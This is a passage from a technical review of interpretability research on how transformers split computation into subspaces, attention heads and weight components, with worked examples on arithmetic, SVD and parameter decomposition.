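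In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers trained to predict sequences from several hidden processes learned to represent each process separately, which takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. Before training, the activations for different processes filled much the same directions. During training, the main directions for each process became orthogonal to those for the others. According to the paper, separate tracking loses accuracy when the variables are not conditionally independent, and the networks then gradually use more dimensions to recover it. Since operators and numbers combine almost freely in arithmetic, the pressure to use fewer dimensions should favour separate subspaces until the network has to combine operator and numbers.

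Subspaces in pretrained language models seem less cleanly separated. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines variables that change independently within a text and finds that they can be accessed selectively, but in subspaces that can overlap and need not be at right angles. The invertible maps that Saha and colleagues used allow for this, whereas a rotation would miss it.

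DAS can find a subspace only for a variable that the researcher has already thought of. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, introduce neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which needs no prior hypothesis:

1. Rotate the activations and divide the new coordinates into small blocks.
2. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour.
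3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the distances between neighbours.
4. Regularly estimate how much information the blocks share, and merge any two that share too much.

A state with two coordinates, a digit from 0 to 9 and an operation that is either 0 or 1, shows why this can work. If the data include all 20 combinations, every point shares its value on each axis with some other point, so its nearest neighbour along that axis is at distance zero. Along the rotated directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), no two points share a value, and the nearest neighbour is at least 0.2 away. Minimising the distance therefore favours the axes that keep the digit and the operation apart.

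Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a toy network that represents 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features form two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. The network stores the groups in orthogonal subspaces, which NDM recovered almost perfectly from the activations alone.

They then tested NDM on five pieces of information that known circuits in GPT-2 Small use, such as the identity of the previous token. They swapped each subspace in turn and used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The coefficient is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for all of it. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering sparse features. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

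The layer-8 tests are the most relevant to arithmetic because the circuit needs two variables there, the position of the repeated name and the name itself. NDM did less well on these tests, scoring 0.63 and 0.50 without adjustment for subspace size, while the clustered features scored 0.73 and 0.74. A high score shows only that each variable's effect is concentrated in some subspace, and both variables could be concentrated in the same one.

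Huang and Hahn report that models with 2 billion parameters have separate subspaces that mediate the routing of facts in the prompt and facts stored in the weights. These subspaces resemble a controller more than the ones found in GPT-2 do, because the routing concerns which source the model draws on. But NDM allows only perpendicular subspaces, and finding a subspace doesn't show which heads or neurons act on it.

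### Orthogonal variables can share attention heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) provides the most direct evidence against inferring separate circuits from separate subspaces. It studies transformers trained on several independent processes, for which theory specifies exactly how the network should update its estimate of each process. The estimates occupy orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but each estimate need not have its own heads, because the theory fixes only the heads' total contribution to each estimate.

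A small example with invented numbers shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the network tracks variables A and B using two earlier tokens. The correct update for A gives a weight of 0.6 to the recent token and 0.4 to the older one. The correct update for B uses only the recent token. A network could devote one head to each variable, but these two heads would also work:

| | Attention to recent token | Attention to older token | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B |
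|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The multipliers come from the heads' output-value circuits. For A, the recent token gets a total weight of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the older one gets 0.4. For B, the recent token gets 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, and the older one gets 0. Both updates are exactly right, although neither head's attention weights match the weights required for either variable.

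Removing head 1 would damage both variables, whereas removing the subspace for A would leave B intact. Ablating subspaces would show a double dissociation here, but ablating heads would not.

In the trained networks, a head can specialise in one process, combine with other heads to serve a single process, or contribute to several. Which of these happens depends on the statistics of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. To recover the totals, the study defines *effective subspace attention*, which combines attention patterns with the output-value circuits, much as the sums above do.

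If training doesn't determine how the work is divided, the division should vary from run to run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, also from ICML 2026, compares language models trained from different initial weights. Heads in the middle layers are the least stable across runs, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. It is also a reason for caution about the three heads that carry *k* in Llama, because a model from another training run might use different heads to carry the same number to the same kind of subspace.

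### Several functions inside one component

Head 1 in the example serves both variables, but it does so with different parts of its output-value matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can separate them. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

**W** = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction **v**, scales the result by σ, and writes it along another direction **u**. For head 1, the decomposition gives B's direction with a scale of 1.5 and A's direction with a scale of 0.5.

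*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applied this decomposition to the attention and MLP matrices of language models. They gave each term a coefficient between 0 and 1 and trained the coefficients to minimize their sum while preserving the model's predictions. In the output-value and MLP matrices, lowering a coefficient replaces part of the term's normal input with its input from an altered prompt.

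Ahmad and colleagues tested this on three tasks: naming the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John, choosing a pronoun, and completing a range of years with a later year. For the first task, earlier work had identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the answer. Ahmad's team found that these heads contain several overlapping functions along different directions, only a few of which matter for the task. In the pronoun task, certain directions consistently pushed the model towards "he" or "she", and changing their strength changed its predictions.

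Ahmad and colleagues conclude that transformer computation is not strictly modular. That seems right if the modules are heads and MLP layers. A circuit diagram that represents a head as one node doesn't distinguish between the head's functions, and ablating the head removes all of them. But the result isn't evidence against treating subspaces as the modules, since the researchers found the separate functions only when they divided each component by direction.

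SVD can still divide a component in the wrong place because it separates terms by size, not function. In head 2 of the example, both multipliers have a size of 0.5, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane of A and B give an equally valid decomposition, including directions that mix the two variables. If the terms mix functions, learning which ones matter can't separate those functions.

### Compact cores that recur across training runs

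If the division between heads is partly accidental, it makes sense to look for what stays the same between networks. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Schiffman looks for directions that vary between inputs and affect the output. The matrix **H** contains the network's activations on many inputs, and **J** records how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in each direction. An SVD of **HJ**ᵀ ranks combinations of the two, and the top few define the core. Schiffman then tests whether the network works with only the core and fails when the core is removed.

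A subspace can pass both checks and still contain information that the network doesn't use. In the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues, where the state is (*x*, 0, *x*) and the first value has no effect, this method would return the direction (1, 0, 1). It would correctly leave out the dormant second value but include the useless first one, because that value always equals the third.

Schiffman's simplest experiment uses three one-layer transformers trained on sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each network has a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional state. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only the core preserved accuracy. The cores of different networks overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as two random subspaces of this size would. Yet a linear map converted one core's states into another's almost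 exactly, with correlations near 0.99. A linear rule fitted to how the core's state changes from one symbol to the next also matched the dynamics of the process that generated the data.

The low overlap isn't evidence of different mechanisms, since the residual stream has no preferred coordinates. The close match is also weaker evidence than it looks. The next symbol depends only on the current one, so the core needs to distinguish only four states, and any four points that span three dimensions can be mapped exactly onto any other such four. Tracking those points from symbol to symbol would reproduce the data's dynamics regardless of how the network used them. The ablations are more informative because they show that three dimensions are enough.

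Three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53 formed compact cores at about the time they began to answer new problems correctly. The cores then grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 under continued weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but the experimenter had to remove many more than before to make the network fail. Turning the penalty off after the network had generalised kept the core compact.

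The penalty encourages redundancy because it depends on the squares of the weights. Suppose the correct answer needs a lead of 1 over the other answers, and every circle of the Fourier method contributes equally. The total penalty is 1² = 1 for one circle with a strength of 1, 2 × (½)² = ½ for two circles with a strength of ½ each, and 1/26 for all 26 circles available modulo 53. The executor's apparent size therefore depends on how long training continued, and destroying one copy that is sufficient by itself may do no visible damage.

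Schiffman also studied six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In the task with Mary and John, the models route the computation through two cores, which are at different sites and have several dimensions each. A linear operator connects the two cores and transfers between model families. For this task, at least, the interaction between the two parts of the computation seems simple enough to write as one matrix.

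### Reuse of the same part

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested reuse at the level of individual weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight, aiming to keep only those a particular subtask needed.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network and an LSTM to add or multiply modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When only the weights for one operation were kept, the feedforward network tended to carry out that operation regardless of the instruction, while the LSTM tended to produce invalid answers. The feedforward result fits a network with a separate executor for each operation and some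 shared machinery for selecting one. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the shared input and output layers may include this machinery.

In a second experiment, the networks had to add the same kinds of numbers twice, computing *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* from separate inputs and giving the answers at separate outputs. One adder could have done both:

| | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, only the weights for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
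| Feedforward, all other weights | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, only the weights for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, all other weights | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give 1%, so the networks had essentially learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were the same. They suggest that sending the numbers to a common adder is hard to learn because the same weights must both move the information and transform it.

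This is less of a problem for a transformer, which applies the same weights at every token and uses attention to move the numbers between tokens. *Assign and Add* and the experiments on months and weekdays in Llama both found adders that serve several kinds of prompt. Lan and Barez (2023) found that GPT-2 uses a common sub-circuit to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. So the early finding that ordinary networks don't reuse their parts no longer holds in general. But the architecture doesn't guarantee reuse. On a test with artificial commands, Csordás and colleagues found that both transformers and LSTMs had learned weights for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed all of them.

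How much reuse researchers find also depends on the size of the parts they count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. With one method of scoring components, two tasks shared 11% to 31% of the components that either used, and with another they shared more. MLP blocks made up most of the shared components, while in the larger circuits heads were more often specific to a task. Two tasks that share a whole MLP block may still use different neurons within it, as with the nodes that Quirke and colleagues counted.

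Circuits can also differ more than the mechanisms they describe. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits for copying in Pythia models on inputs from different frequency bands. Seven of the eight induction heads in the 410-million-parameter model were in a core shared by all the bands, as were all the induction heads in the 1-billion-parameter model. Circuit size also depended on the search algorithm, with one algorithm needing 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as another to reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well.

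### Subspaces of weights are not subspaces of activations

Activations change from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can copy the activations in a controller subspace from "9 − 2" into "7 + 3". The weights are the same for both prompts, so there is nothing to swap in a subspace of the weights. Papers about the two kinds of subspace often use similar terms.

Xu found the "execution manifolds" mentioned earlier by saving copies of the weight matrices every 100 training steps and treating each 128-by-128 matrix as a point with 16,384 coordinates. During training, these points moved mostly along three to five directions. Xu also reports that training on a mixture of tasks produces "unified execution manifolds". Here "unified" means that training moved the weights along a common set of directions, not that the tasks share an executor.

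Even as a finding about training, three to five dimensions out of 16,384 is less surprising than it seems, because a long random walk through a space with very many dimensions is almost as low-dimensional. The share of the walk's variation along its *n*th principal component is roughly proportional to 1/*n*², so the first six components capture about 90% of the variation, the threshold Xu used.

### Parameter decomposition and the size of a part

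Parameter decomposition splits a model's trained weights into parts, rather than tracing how training produced them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rank-one *subcomponent* of a weight matrix, **uv**ᵀ, as the basic unit. Like a term in an SVD, each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, so it links the weights to the activation subspaces they act on. Unlike SVD terms, subcomponents need not be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns.

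An auxiliary network estimates which subcomponents matter at each token. Training favors decompositions in which few subcomponents matter and the rest can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. An adversarial search looks for the combinations that change the output most.

This strict requirement rules out a trivial solution, in which each training example gets its own made-up component that produces the right output. It also turns the hope of combining explanations into something testable. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sets of components that matter for inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the explanations combine, a network built from both sets should still treat each input as before:

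*f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁)

and likewise for *x*₂. Bushnaq and colleagues criticise methods that learn a mask and use it directly as the ablation, because the result may not survive partial removal of the supposedly irrelevant weights. The weight masks of Csordás and colleagues seem open to this objection.

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 at each token. Keeping only those with any estimated importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly its loss 12% of the way through training. In the worst-case test, the KL divergence between the original and resulting output distributions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal.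 Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations to combine, and full robustness might exclude decompositions they would consider valid.

In the attention layers, the subcomponents usually span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer together direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention in every head where it had been strong. The heads seem to carry information from largely different subspaces, though the evidence for this is weak. So several heads can share one mechanism for selecting tokens while carrying different information, and analyzing each head separately would miss this.

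The same layer shows why a short list of parts isn't enough. Its attention scores are an exact sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use form 720 possible pairs, and a small number of these stand out. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or a similar word comes earlier. Two key subcomponents detect those earlier words. Describing the query subcomponent alone would therefore omit its function, which is to recognise phrases such as "there is".

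Interactions in MLP layers are harder to describe because they pass through non-linear neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues report only preliminary results on these interactions and say they have not yet explained the model's computational graph. This is a serious gap for arithmetic, where the operation and the operands may interact inside the MLP.

Scaling the method up is also difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each rank-one component to one feature of the activations and train the components to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix. They tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language model had to pick, from five examples, the only one that did not activate a given component. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% of the time, the chance level, with the method of Bushnaq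 and colleagues. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and they applied the older method to a single matrix in a much deeper model than the one it was demonstrated on.

Cao and colleagues also estimate how strongly two components interact, using a score that is large when the components are active on the same data and one writes in a direction close to the one the other reads. If those directions are orthogonal, the score is zero. Orthogonal subspaces can therefore reduce the number of direct interactions, although two values in orthogonal directions can still affect the same neuron or attention score.

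The new method scales better partly because it drops the requirement that allowed explanations of separate components to be combined. Cao and colleagues left out the ablation objectives after finding that their effects were mixed or negative. The resulting components may be easier to interpret individually, but that doesn't show that a researcher can explain two of them separately and predict what they do together.
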